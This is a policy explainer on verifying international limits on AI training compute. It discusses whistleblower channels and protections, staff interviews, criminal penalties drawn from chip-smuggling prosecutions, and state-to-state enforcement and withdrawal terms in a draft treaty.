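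Negotiators could exempt a fixed number of military chips from inspection, but the risk of doing so depends on the cap. With 10,000 exempt H100s, a government could break a limit of 10^24 FLOP in 2.3 days but would need more than six years to break a limit of 10^27. Even with the higher limit, the other side would need some way to confirm that the exempt sites held only 10,000 chips.

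## Whistleblowers and staff interviews

Inspectors need a reason to visit an undeclared building, and at a declared one the host can cover equipment and close rooms. People who work in these buildings have already seen what is inside. A whistleblower is an insider who deliberately reports a violation. Other insiders may accidentally reveal one in an interview when their answers conflict with the declaration or with each other.

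Insiders can also explain why something happened. A meter might show that a cluster was training a model while its log recorded customer requests. An engineer whose manager ordered the false entry can show that it was deliberate. For hidden sites, an address is the most useful thing an insider can provide. Parshall's random search for a covert run of 10^26 FLOP, split into groups of 16 chips, takes about 5,300 visits, but a correct address reduces that to one.

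*Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists who would know about each kind of violation. Misuse of a declared cluster involves the researchers who run the job, the officials who order it, the cluster's managers and anyone who defeats the monitoring equipment. A hidden data center also needs builders, maintenance workers, guards, suppliers, and staff to handle contracts and payments. It therefore has the most potential witnesses, and it is also the violation that instruments are worst at detecting.

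### From suspicion to inspection

A technician servicing the cooling in a building missing from the register might see 125 servers with eight AI chips each. The technician may not know that this is a violation, because few employees see what their employer has declared. Even one who does know has to weigh the risk of losing their job or going to prison against the chance that a report will achieve anything.

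Informants also need a safe way to send their reports. Encryption protects a message in transit, but not from a camera behind the sender or spyware on the sender's computer. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore proposes that the verifier physically secure a building near the operator's offices. The operator would have to send relevant employees there at regular intervals for visits of equal length, so that a visit would not mark anyone as an informant.

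The verifier then looks for corroboration. A thousand chips draw about 1 MW, so there should be a matching electricity bill or on-site generator, and someone must have bought the cooling equipment. The verifier can ask other employees about the building during their own routine visits without revealing that anyone has reported it. If the evidence supports the report, the verifier can request a challenge inspection. The request should leave out details that only the technician could have known, such as the exact number of servers.

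Officials need to assess whistleblower reports quickly under a strict cap. A US bill on chip smuggling, discussed below, would give them 60 days to decide whether a report is credible. In that time, about 390 H100s running at half their peak speed could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP.

### The chance that somebody reports

The formula for finding false records by random checks also gives the chance that an insider reports a violation. If m people know about the violation and each independently has a probability q of reporting it within a year, the chance of at least one report is 1 − (1 − q)^m. With 200 insiders and a 1% chance each, that is about 87%. The result depends heavily on q, and the 1% is only an illustration because nobody has measured the rate for breaches of an AI agreement.

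| People who know | 1% a year each: chance of a report in a year | 1% a year each: chance in 100 days | 0.1% a year each: chance of a report in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 3% | 1% |
| 50 | 39% | 13% | 5% |
| 200 | 87% | 42% | 18% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 94% | 63% |

Frontier projects have involved enough people to make a report likely if everyone knew that the work was prohibited. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* counts 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini, and the lists probably leave out the staff who build and maintain data centers. But an operator could reduce m, the number of people who know that the work is prohibited, by telling most of the team that the run was permitted. If only 20 people knew otherwise, the chance of a report in a year would be 18%.

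The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because the same vetting and fear affect everyone on a project. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the operator's security measures silence the whole team, and that otherwise each member has a 2% chance of reporting. The average is still 1% per person, but for 200 people the chance of a report falls from 87% to 49%, and adding people cannot raise it above 50%. Dependence can sometimes help the verifier, since one person who reports and comes to no harm may encourage others.

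As AI systems take over engineering work, there will probably be fewer human witnesses. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests requiring developers to train these systems to refuse prohibited work and report it. A violator could remove that training, but whoever removed it would be a potential witness.

### Interviewing staff

Interviews can help more people realize that something is wrong. In one procedure from *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, the operator loads its declarations onto a computer, and an employee reads the parts that concern his or her own work. Representatives of both sides supervise but cannot see the screen. The verifier learns whether the employee thinks the declaration is accurate but does not see the text, and a hash confirms that it matches what the operator submitted elsewhere. An engineer who believed a run was permitted might discover this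 way that the operator had never declared it.

The operator might leave knowledgeable people off the interview list or send impostors. The verifier can check the list against publications and social media, and test whether interviewees know what their jobs require. Each impostor also becomes a potential whistleblower. Interviewing everybody is impractical at the largest firms in the supply chain, such as TSMC and Amazon's cloud business, which have around 100,000 employees each.

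Random interviews can reach people who know about a violation without getting them to reveal it. If 20 of 1,000 employees know and the verifier interviews 100 at random, it has an 88% chance of interviewing at least one of the 20. If each of them has only a 10% chance of revealing the violation when interviewed, the verifier has an 18% chance of learning about it. Better lie detection would help, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* advises against developing it because governments could abuse it.

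Frightened employees may refuse to be interviewed whether or not they have anything to reveal. Weapons inspectors in Iraq ran into this problem in 2002 and 2003. A UN resolution let them interview scientists without Iraqi officials present and take the scientists and their families abroad. In March 2003, the chief inspector, Hans Blix, told the Security Council that 10 of the 38 people his team had asked for private interviews had agreed to the team's terms. Iraq turned out to have no stockpiles of banned weapons, so a refusal to talk was poor evidence of guilt.

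### What protection requires

*Article X* from If Anyone Builds It, part of a version of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, has the fullest set of protections for people who report a breach of a compute cap. It covers employees, contractors, public officials, suppliers and researchers who report in good faith, as well as relatives and close associates at risk. Reports must contain credible information about actual or planned violations, such as hidden chips, undeclared data centers, prohibited training or false declarations.

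Governments would have to prevent retaliation against whistleblowers, including dismissal, blacklisting, prosecution, visa cancellation and violence. Mistreating a whistleblower or revealing a protected person's identity without authorization would violate the treaty. The treaty's agency and each government would run connected reporting channels that accept anonymous reports.

Secrecy contracts would be void wherever they restrict a protected report. The need for this became clear in 2024, when news broke that OpenAI had made departing employees choose between giving up vested equity and signing broad secrecy and non-disparagement terms. According to LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, the terms would have barred them for life from criticizing the company, even using public facts. OpenAI apologized and promised to drop the terms from future contracts. LawAI notes that a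 contract can deter a whistleblower even when a court might refuse to enforce it.

People who report on their own state gain little from a right to get their jobs back. The draft would oblige governments to offer them and their families asylum or humanitarian protection, travel documents and safe transit. It also mentions incentives but doesn't specify a reward.

### Which laws would cover a report about a compute cap

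No law in force was written for this situation, and the answer often depends on who set the cap.

| Law or proposal | Latest status | Does it protect someone who reports a breached compute cap? |
|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | In force | Yes, if a law or regulation sets the cap |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Some safety staff, if the breach creates a catastrophic danger or violates SB 53 itself |
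| EU Whistleblower Directive | Has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026 | Only if the breach also violates EU law |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | US bill, not law as of July 2026 | Yes, if federal law sets the cap |
| Stop Stealing Our Chips Act | US bill, passed by the Senate in May 2026 | Only if the chips moved in breach of US export controls |
| Article X | Draft treaty clause | Yes |

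California's Section 1102.5 matters most in practice because most frontier developers have their headquarters there. It protects employees who report a violation of any federal, state or local law to a government agency or within the company. It would not normally protect employees who report a breach of a voluntary cap, or of a treaty limit that American law has not yet made binding on companies.

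SB 53, the state's frontier AI law, adds protection for reports of serious danger even when nobody has broken a law. The danger must involve a catastrophic risk, such as an incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. This protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so the cooling technician would not qualify. But SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If a company wrote a compute cap into its framework, breaking the cap would arguably violate state law, and section 1102.5 would then protect any employee who reported it. SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, according to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026).

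The EU Whistleblower Directive protects employees, contractors, suppliers' staff and people who help them report. Once whistleblowers show that they made a report and then suffered harm, the employer has to prove that the two were unconnected. The EU's AI Act sets no compute cap, but it requires developers to notify the European Commission of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Someone who revealed that a company had hidden such a model would therefore be reporting a breach of the Act. The directive leaves national rules on classified information in place, which limits its value at military sites.

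Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect reports of federal violations involving AI and of substantial, specific dangers to the public. Workers who proved retaliation could get their jobs back with double back pay, and employers could not use secrecy contracts against them. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but identify several gaps. A report about danger would qualify only if the company had failed to "appropriately respond", a phrase the bill does not define. Reports of state law violations would not qualify, and the bill would not protect a worker's visa status.

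The bill also omits outside evaluators who test a company's models without being its employees or contractors. It could leave out an auditor's staff checking a share cap too, although they would be among the people most likely to notice false figures.

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay people whose information leads to a fine for breaking US export controls. The Senate-passed text sets the reward at 10% to 30% of the money collected (congress.wiki, 2026). Foreigners qualify, so a warehouse worker in Malaysia could claim it. A House committee approved its own version 43 to 1 in April 2026 (Bill Sponsor, *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, 2025), and the bill was pending in the House in June (whistleblower.law, *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act Would Close a Critical Whistleblower Gap*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) lists three chip bills cleared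 on December 3 for the annual defense bill, and this one is not among them.

Even if it passes, it will not cover someone who reports a prohibited training run on chips that the operator bought legally. Its reward rules also suit a strict cap poorly, because compliance staff who learn of a violation through their work can generally claim a reward only after reporting it internally and waiting 120 days. In that time, 230 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP, which takes them a hundred days. There are exceptions to the waiting period, for example if the company is obstructing an investigation.

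### Do rewards and protection work?

The US financial markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), runs the best-known reward program, which was the model for the chip bill. It awarded about $600 million in 2023. Since awards are at most 30% of the fines, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* infers that whistleblowers contributed to at least about $2 billion in fines. This shows that informants supply valuable information, but some might have come forward without a reward.

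Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 41% of the cases in health care, where insiders can often sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the proceeds, but only 14% in other industries. Health care differs in other ways too, so rewards may not explain the whole gap. Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) studied variation in the size of rewards under the law that allows these suits. Higher rewards led to more suits, and a larger share of them won government backing or ended in a settlement, so the additional reports were not mostly worthless.

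The evidence on legal protection is less encouraging. Dyck and colleagues found that 82% of the employees named as whistleblowers had been fired, had quit under pressure or had seen their responsibilities change significantly. Many of these cases predate the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which protects people who report fraud at listed companies. But according to Gitau and colleagues, officials dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 complaints under the act, many because the employee worked for a subsidiary. Small gaps in coverage can therefore leave many people unprotected.

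Rewards based on fines would not work against a government that breaks a treaty, because it is unlikely to pay a fine. The parties would instead need to put money into a fund in advance and set a reward for each kind of confirmed violation. They would also have to pay quickly. American tax informants have often waited about a decade for large awards, because the government first has to collect the disputed tax.

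### Mordechai Vanunu and Dimona

Mordechai Vanunu worked as a technician at Dimona, Israel's secret nuclear site, for about nine years. He took some 60 photographs there and gave them to the *Sunday Times* in London. The newspaper had nuclear scientists question him and study the pictures before it published the story in October 1986. The scientists concluded that Israel had enough material for 100 to 200 warheads, far more than most outsiders had thought. The photographs showed an underground plutonium plant that American inspectors had failed to find on repeated visits in the 1960s.

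Israeli agents had already lured Vanunu to Rome, drugged him and taken him to Israel by sea. A court sentenced him to 18 years in prison, and he spent more than 11 of them in solitary confinement. After his release in 2004, the government still barred him from leaving the country. His report led to no inspection because Israel had never joined the treaty that would have required one.

The case also gives a rough idea of how rare such reports can be. The newspaper reported that about 150 people had access to the underground plant. If that number held for the roughly 20 years the plant had been running, there was one public report in 3,000 person-years, or about 0.03% per person per year. At that rate, 200 insiders would have only a 6% chance of producing a report in a year. A single case cannot establish a rate, and some employees may have talked secretly to foreign intelligence services.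 Vanunu also had no official channel, reward or offer of asylum. Still, based on this case, 1% seems optimistic for a secret state program with loyal staff.

### False reports

Rewards and asylum give people a reason to invent violations. An Iraqi asylum seeker in Germany, code-named Curveball, made up a story about mobile biological weapons laboratories, and the US government used it to justify the 2003 invasion of Iraq. American intelligence officers had not questioned him themselves. A rival government could also plant a false report to get inspectors into a sensitive site.

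Even a low rate of false reports could overwhelm inspectors. If 100,000 employees each had a 0.1% yearly chance of making a false report, they would file about 100 a year, five times the number of challenge inspections the draft treaty allows in one country. A few people can also overload a reporting system. In 2024, two people filed more than 14,000 of the roughly 25,000 tips the SEC received.

The usual safeguard against false reports is to make lying risky and pay only for confirmed information. The Senate's chip bill would allow rewards only for information submitted under penalty of perjury. Officials could bar people who repeatedly submitted reports that were not credible, and anyone who knowingly lied would lose protection against retaliation. Whistleblower.law, the website of a law firm that represents whistleblowers, cites the SEC program as evidence that such safeguards work. They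 deter individual fraudsters better than they deter a hostile intelligence service, which would not care about the reward. The verifier therefore has to corroborate a report before asking for an inspection.

### Trade secrets

A company may fear that an employee will hand its model or code to a competitor and call it whistleblowing. In most cases, the verifier needs neither, because an address, a date and a description of the work are usually enough to start an investigation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that the two sides agree in advance on what employees may disclose and what the verifier may ask. Employees could then tell their employer if the verifier pressed them for other secrets.

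According to LawAI, people who reveal trade secrets are immune from lawsuits and prosecution under American trade-secret law if they tell a federal, state or local official, or a lawyer, in confidence and solely to report a suspected violation of the law. The immunity does not cover reports to an international agency or a foreign government. An American engineer who gave technical details directly to Chinese inspectors could even face economic espionage charges. A treaty would therefore need a domestic law that either extends the immunity to reports made to the treaty's agency or has a national office pass reports on to it.

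### Insiders in authoritarian states

Whistleblowing is likely to work better in some countries than in others. An employee in California can turn to lawyers, journalists and courts. A Chinese employee who gave secrets to a foreign body could face a long prison sentence, and relatives could suffer too. Under an agreement between the United States and China, whistleblowers would be more likely to expose American violations than Chinese ones, so the United States would learn little from an absence of reports from China.

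Regular visits to the verifier's building would reduce this imbalance because employees would not have to take the first step. The verifier would also have a record of who should appear and could ask to see anyone who suddenly stopped coming. Asylum helps people who can leave the country, but a government can keep employees' families at home or send only employees it trusts. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* accepts that a state might find enough loyal accomplices and isolate them well enough that all of them lie successfully.

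States can also recruit secret informants and intercept communications, which doesn't require official channels or the other side's cooperation. But this evidence is harder to show to other countries without exposing the source, so insider reports are most useful as leads that inspectors can confirm. Silence from a tightly controlled workforce should barely reduce suspicion.

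## Criminal penalties and responses to a violation

A treaty binds states, so if a company exceeds a compute cap, the treaty can oblige the company's government to stop the work, but it cannot send anyone to prison. Criminal law applies to the people who would carry out a diversion, such as the executive who orders a prohibited run, the engineer who disables a meter or the trader who sells unregistered chips. An agreement needs criminal law for cases where a company cheats while its government complies, and obligations on states for cases where the government itself cheats and so will not prosecute.

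### How a treaty reaches individuals

Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires each member to ban people and companies on its territory from doing anything the treaty forbids states to do, and to make violations a crime. The ban must also cover the member's citizens when they act abroad. The United States complied by passing a law in 1998 that allows prison sentences of any number of years, and life imprisonment or death if someone dies.

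Broad treaty language can cause trouble in a criminal statute. American prosecutors used the 1998 act implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention against a Pennsylvania woman who had spread irritant chemicals on a rival's door and mailbox. In 2014, the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had not clearly meant the act to cover such a local crime. A compute law should therefore state numerical thresholds and avoid a general ban on "dangerous AI".

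Scher and colleagues cite the 1998 act as a precedent for binding private companies, but their draft treaty is less explicit than the chemical weapons treaty. No party may let anyone in its jurisdiction exceed the training limits, but the draft does not explicitly require a breach to be a crime. Its only direct instruction on penalties concerns restricted AI research, where each party must pass the laws it needs to impose penalties that are proportionate and heavy enough to deter. The version on If Anyone Builds It has nearly the same clause. "Heavy enough" could mean a fine in one country and decades in prison in another, so negotiators might have to agree on minimum penalties.

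The draft covers research projects that cross borders. It forbids parties to fund, host or supervise prohibited research, among other kinds of help. If a company in one country hires an engineer in a second to operate chips in a third, all three governments must act.

### The deterrence condition

A rational violator compares the gain from cheating with the punishment it can expect. Cheating does not pay if

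p × L > G

where p is the probability of punishment, L the loss that the punishment causes and G the gain, assuming that the violator keeps it. The table applies the condition to some invented cases. It assumes that the trader would pay $1 million to avoid each year in prison.

| Violator and punishment | Gain | Loss if punished | Probability of punishment needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trader: $1 million fine and one year in prison | $1.5 million | $2 million | 75% |
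| Trader: $1 million fine and five years in prison | $1.5 million | $6 million | 25% |
| Company: $1 million fine | $500 million | $1 million | No probability is high enough |
| Company: 3% of its $50 billion revenue | $500 million | $1.5 billion | 33% |
| State: sanctions | $100 billion | $50 billion | No probability is high enough |
| State: sanctions and the end of the agreement | $100 billion | $400 billion | 25% |

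A fine that would ruin a trader may be a minor business expense for a frontier developer, but the developer's executives would have to serve any prison sentence themselves. A state can't be imprisoned or forced to pay a fine. If it violates a cap, it mainly risks the other side ending its own restraint, and possibly a loss of trade.

The probability of punishment, p, is also lower than the probability of detection. Suppose that monitors detect 80% of violations, the verifier can prove half of those, and the other parties respond to half of the proven cases. Then p is 20%, and the loss has to be more than five times the gain to deter a violation. Even perfect detection would raise p only to 25%, so the parties would gain more by making proof and response more reliable.

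### Cheaters who want to stay hidden

The cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell introduced the idea of a covert adversary, a party that will cheat only if it is likely to stay hidden. Cankaya applies this idea to states under an AI agreement. A defender has to block every method available to an openly hostile attacker, which can try each one as often as it likes, whereas a covert adversary loses if it is detected even once.

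Even weak monitoring can be useful against a long violation. A measure with a 5% chance of exposing a violation each month has about a 46% chance of exposing one that lasts a year. A second, independent measure of the same strength raises that to 71%. If the violation lasts only 100 days, the first measure alone has about a 16% chance of exposing it.

Cankaya points out that a cheater can rehearse an attack on a replica of the monitoring system and use it only once it works reliably, so the real attack may be unlikely to fail. Being able to blame a malfunction also weakens deterrence.

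The model also assumes that the violator will still care about exposure when it is caught. A government that believed it was a month away from a decisive advantage might accept exposure and even expel the inspectors. Deterrence then depends on how quickly the other parties can respond and how much computation the violator can finish before they do.

### Smuggling cases as a test

American export control law is the closest existing test of criminal penalties for diverting AI chips. Under the Export Control Reform Act, a person who willfully breaks the rules faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million for each violation. The Commerce Department can also impose civil penalties without proving intent, up to the greater of about $300,000 (before adjustment for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction.

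EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* describes prosecutions of 14 people. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) reports that the front company in the Supermicro case forwarded $510 million of its $2.5 billion in servers to China. According to the Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026), a new indictment adds a defendant and alleges that the group worked partly for Megaspeed, the cloud company that had imported far more chips than Nvidia counted at its sites.

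One defendant, the broker Willy Sun, has pleaded guilty. *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026) lists the four counts as conspiracy to violate export controls, conspiracy to smuggle, conspiracy to defraud the United States, and obstruction of justice. Supermicro's co-founder Wally Liaw pleaded not guilty, and EconoTimes reports that another defendant remains at large in Taiwan. Neither Supermicro nor Nvidia is a defendant.

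The other cases are smaller. The Justice Department announced the newest in *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026). Fortune (2025) details the shipments in the Tampa case.

| Case | Hardware | Charges | Reported progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earthmade Computer, near Los Angeles | Servers worth more than $300 million | Three counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls (Justice Department) | Owner arrested in October 2026 |
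| Hao Global, near Houston | H100s and H200s worth at least $160 million, including attempted exports | Smuggling and unlawful export activities (Justice Department) | Owner and company pleaded guilty in October 2025 |
| ALX Solutions, near Los Angeles | Chips worth tens of millions of dollars | Violating the Export Control Reform Act (Justice Department) | Two people arrested in August 2025 |
| Janford Realtor, Tampa | 400 A100s in two shipments; officers stopped two more (Fortune) | Conspiracy to violate export controls (Justice Department) | Four people charged in November 2025 |

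Sentences can be far below the maximum. *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme* (Clough, 2026) reports that a California court imposed a sentence of a year and a day for conspiring to export AI chips to China. In an older case involving circuits with military uses, an engineer received 63 months and a $300,000 fine, according to the Justice Department.

The chance of punishment also seems low. By Dennis's count, the hardware and payments in four cases total about $974 million. That would buy about 31,000 H100-equivalents at roughly $31,000 each, or 5% of the 660,000 that Epoch AI estimates smugglers had moved into China by the end of 2025. Counting all $2.5 billion in the Supermicro case raises the share to about 14%. The comparison is crude because Epoch AI's estimate is very uncertain and some of the charged shipments never arrived. But if a smuggler has a 10% chance of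 a sentence of a year and a day, the expected punishment is only 37 days in prison.

Fines also deter poorly when punishment is unlikely. Fox 26 Houston's *Feds say Houston-linked ‘Operation Gatekeeper’ broke $160M A.I. chip smuggling pipeline* reports that Hao Global could be fined up to twice its gross gain. For a company that kept its gain, a fine that size would deter only if the chance of punishment were above 50%. At a 10% chance, the fine would have to exceed ten times the gain, which many small traders could never pay. Raising the chance of punishment would deter them more than raising the maximum fine. Research on ordinary crime also finds much more consistent evidence that certain punishment deters than that severe punishment does.

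### Civil penalties in AI laws

California's SB 53 sets civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. They apply when a large developer fails to publish a required document, makes a false statement about its risks, fails to report a serious incident or doesn't follow its own safety framework. Only the state's attorney general can sue. *Trust but Verify* presents the law as a way of gathering evidence for later policy, which may help explain why the penalties are modest.

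If a developer had written a compute cap into its framework, the fine for breaking it would be small compared with the cost of a large run. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes 230 H100s about a hundred days, or 552,000 chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, that costs about $1.1 million, so the maximum fine would almost double the cost. A run of 10^27 FLOP would cost about $1.1 billion, and the fine would add less than 0.1%. Fines under the EU's AI Act scale better because the European Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

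The main American bills on AI chips would not make it a crime to exceed a compute limit. The Chip Security Act covers the location of exported chips, and the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would reward informants. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 comes closer. It would require developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 operations to take part in a federal evaluation program before deployment or pay at least $1 million a day, but it would not limit how much computation they could use.

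### The offenses a cap would need

The law would need to criminalize lying about chips and interfering with inspections, as well as prohibited runs, because prosecutors may never recover proof of what the chips computed. Lying and interference are often easier to prove. The table gives a workable list of offenses. Its intent requirements are modeled on American law, and other countries would word them differently.

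| Offense | Example | What prosecutors would have to prove about intent |
|---|---|---|
| Exceeding the cap | Ordering a run above the limit | The person knew the facts that put the run above the limit |
| False declaration | Leaving a building out of the register | The person knew that the statement was false |
| Tampering with monitors | Feeding a meter a false signal | The person meant to defeat the monitoring |
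| Unlicensed transfer | Selling registered chips without approval | The person knew that the transfer was unlawful |
| Obstruction | Swapping serial numbers before an inspection | The person meant to impede the inspectors |

Whether a violation is a crime depends on intent. A technician who breaks a seal to replace a failed chip has not criminally tampered with the seal, and a clerk who mistypes a serial number has not knowingly made a false declaration. A regulator could handle such cases with small civil penalties that require no proof of intent.

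"Willfully" is a demanding standard that, in American export cases, generally requires that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful. Export Compliance Daily's *Chinese Nationals Used US Firm to Illegally Export Chip Tech to China* (2025) reports that prosecutors in the ALX case alleged that the defendants acted "knowingly and willfully". False paperwork helps prove willfulness because honest exporters have little reason to disguise a shipment.

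Knowledge would be harder to prove inside an AI company. An engineer may believe that a run is permitted, and an executive may avoid asking whether it is. American courts can treat deliberate avoidance of the truth as knowledge, but prosecutors still have to prove that the executive suspected it. A company could make knowledge easier to prove by requiring a named officer to sign each declaration. Under a share cap, if experts disagree about whether a project counts as capabilities research, a jury could hardly find that a manager knew the label was false.

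The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires the parties to assume that any unauthorized AI development that breaks the limits is aimed at superintelligence. That may be reasonable between states, which have to act before they can prove a motive. But a criminal court could not convict a person on the same assumption, since prosecutors must normally prove intent.

### Punishment and self-reporting

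Heavy penalties can discourage companies from reporting their own violations. Suppose a company discovers that one of its teams exceeded the cap. If it stays silent, it has a 10% chance of a $100 million penalty, an expected cost of $10 million. If reporting the breach halves the penalty, reporting costs $50 million, so silence is cheaper. Doubling all penalties would double both costs, and silence would still be cheaper.

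The company benefits from reporting its violation only if the penalty discount is larger than 1 − p, where p is the chance of punishment if it stays silent. If that chance is 10%, the discount has to exceed 90%. Leniency therefore has to be most generous where monitoring is weakest. American antitrust enforcers reached a similar conclusion about secret cartels, and they offer full immunity to the first company that confesses. Because being first matters, each cartel member also has a reason to distrust the others.

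The parties could limit abuse of leniency by granting it only to a company that reported its violation before learning of an investigation, stopped the run, preserved the records and gave up what it had gained. The last condition is hard to meet under a compute cap, because a company can delete a prohibited model but its researchers still know what they learned. A company that could keep that knowledge and still receive leniency might break the cap with a plan to confess afterward.

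Individuals need a separate incentive, because an employee may fear prison even when the company expects leniency. Sun's plea agreement requires him to provide information and testimony if prosecutors ask. But plea deals like this come after an arrest, and an agreement on AI needs the information before the run finishes.

Corporate liability covers cases in which no single person knew enough to be convicted. American law can hold a company guilty of a crime that an employee committed on the job, if the employee acted at least partly for the company's benefit. A court can order outside monitoring as well as a fine. Executives may agree to a corporate fine to protect themselves, so prosecutors would need to be able to charge both the company and its executives.

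### When the government gave the order

Criminal law works best when the government wants to enforce the cap. Willing governments can also help with enforcement across borders. In Taiwan, for example, Keelung prosecutors indicted nine people in August 2026, alleging that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia B300 chips had entered China, according to EconoTimes. But a state will rarely prosecute people for following its own secret orders, and it can classify the evidence and pardon anyone convicted.

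Another state can sometimes prosecute instead. MCAC's *Chinese National Sentenced for Acting at North Korea’s Direction to Export Firearms* reports that a US court sentenced Shenghua Wen to 96 months in prison for shipping weapons and other military items to North Korea. North Korean officials had directed the shipments and wired Wen about $2 million. The prosecution was possible because Wen was in California. By contrast, none of the five Chinese military officers whom the United States charged with hacking in 2014 came to trial.

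Scher and colleagues suggest that the parties might extend the concept of crimes against humanity to researchers who deliberately try to build superintelligence at humanity's expense. The International Criminal Court tries such crimes, but neither the United States nor China is a member.

A domestic law that makes exceeding the cap a crime has some value even against a government that intends to cheat, because engineers can recognize an order to exceed it as illegal. The government then has to hide the purpose of the run from them, rely on people willing to break the law, or grant an exemption, which creates another record. Each option slows the project or gives insiders more to report.

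### Responses between states

Under the draft treaty, a party that suspects a violation first notifies the other, which must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days, compared with ten days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Even five days is long under a strict cap, because 10,000 H100s could perform more than 2 × 10^24 FLOP in that time, twice the cap.

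If a meter or camera stops sending data, the mildest response is to demand that the operator restore access and keep the chips off until inspectors have recounted them. Complying does little harm to an honest operator, so the other side can make the demand without first proving bad faith. For a confirmed violation, the executive council may impose extra monitoring or restrictions, require the state to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend stronger action.

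A range of responses makes the threat of punishment more credible. If the only punishment were to end the agreement, neither side would use it over a hundred missing chips. Taking away hardware seems especially suitable because it reduces the violator's capacity to cheat again. A state that hid 1,000 chips, for example, might have to surrender 2,000. The injured party could also exceed the cap by the same amount, but a second prohibited run would add to the danger.

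The council is the weak point because, unless the parties add an exception, the United States and China could each veto a finding that it had broken the treaty, just as each could block an inspection. In practice, each side would have to respond to the other's violations on its own.

The draft allows a party with credible evidence of prohibited work aimed at superintelligence to take "protective actions", which include cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military attacks on AI hardware. Except in emergencies, the party must first try measures such as sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must also state publicly what it is targeting and what would make it stop. The other parties agree not to treat a measured action as aggression, and the council reviews the action afterward.

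A threat to bomb data centers may not be credible between nuclear powers, and a country whose data centers were bombed would be unlikely to see the strike as measured. The threat is more credible against a weaker state, but that state would also have more reason to fear a false accusation.

Sanctions have a mixed record. Scher and colleagues note that the UN lifted most of its nuclear sanctions on Iran after the country accepted limits on its program in 2015. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, tested a nuclear weapon in 2006 and continued its program despite sanctions. Countries can also be slow to respond when an arms control partner breaks an agreement. The United States publicly accused Russia of violating the INF Treaty in 2014 but did not withdraw until 2019. A response that slow would be useless under a compute cap, since a violator could finish many prohibited runs in the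 meantime.

### Withdrawal

A party to the draft treaty may withdraw with 12 months' notice if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires only 90 days. During the notice period, the departing state must hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. It could still face protective actions after it withdraws.

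Scher and colleagues found no clear precedent for terms this strict. A state that leaves to build more powerful AI will probably refuse to surrender its chips. The clause would still be useful because refusal would give the other parties an early, unambiguous warning.

They also list ways to make withdrawal harder in practice. The parties could give each other remote shut-offs, put chip licenses under the control of several countries, or place important data centers in third countries, which could seize them if the owner withdrew. These measures would not depend on a court or a council vote, but they would require each government to let foreigners shut down computers that its economy relies on.

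## What verification costs in secrecy, false alarms and political consent

Few governments would give foreigners a way to shut down their computers. Even milder measures carry risks for the monitored state, because inspectors and meters can reveal its secrets to a rival, and a false alarm can lead to punishment even if it has complied with the cap.

### Why openness can prevent an agreement

Arms races are expensive, yet states rarely agree to limit them. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states refuse because inspectors who see enough to rule out cheating may also see things that would help the rival in a war or an arms race. They consider the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, incomplete because a state could prove its compliance by letting its rival inspect anything.

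Monitoring must therefore make detection likely enough to deter cheating without revealing so much that the monitoring state would gain more by exploiting the information than by keeping the agreement. If deterring cheating takes more monitoring than the monitored state can safely allow, no agreement is possible.

Coe and Vaynman put the first requirement into a formula. Leaving out the discount on future payoffs, it is

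[λ + τ × (1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

where λ is the chance that a secret weapons effort succeeds within a given period, τ the chance that monitors detect an effort that has not yet succeeded, S the most that the agreement can offer a state for complying, G the gain from success and k the cost of trying. Take invented values of 100 for S, 500 for G and 5 for k. If λ is 10%, monitors need at least a 39% chance of detecting the effort. If λ is 20%, they need 94%. Under a compute cap, better algorithms would raise λ, because a violator could finish a dangerous model sooner, so monitoring would have to improve too.

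In the model, if monitoring revealed only whether a state was complying, the two sides could always find an agreement that left both better off, and the monitoring would not have to be perfect.

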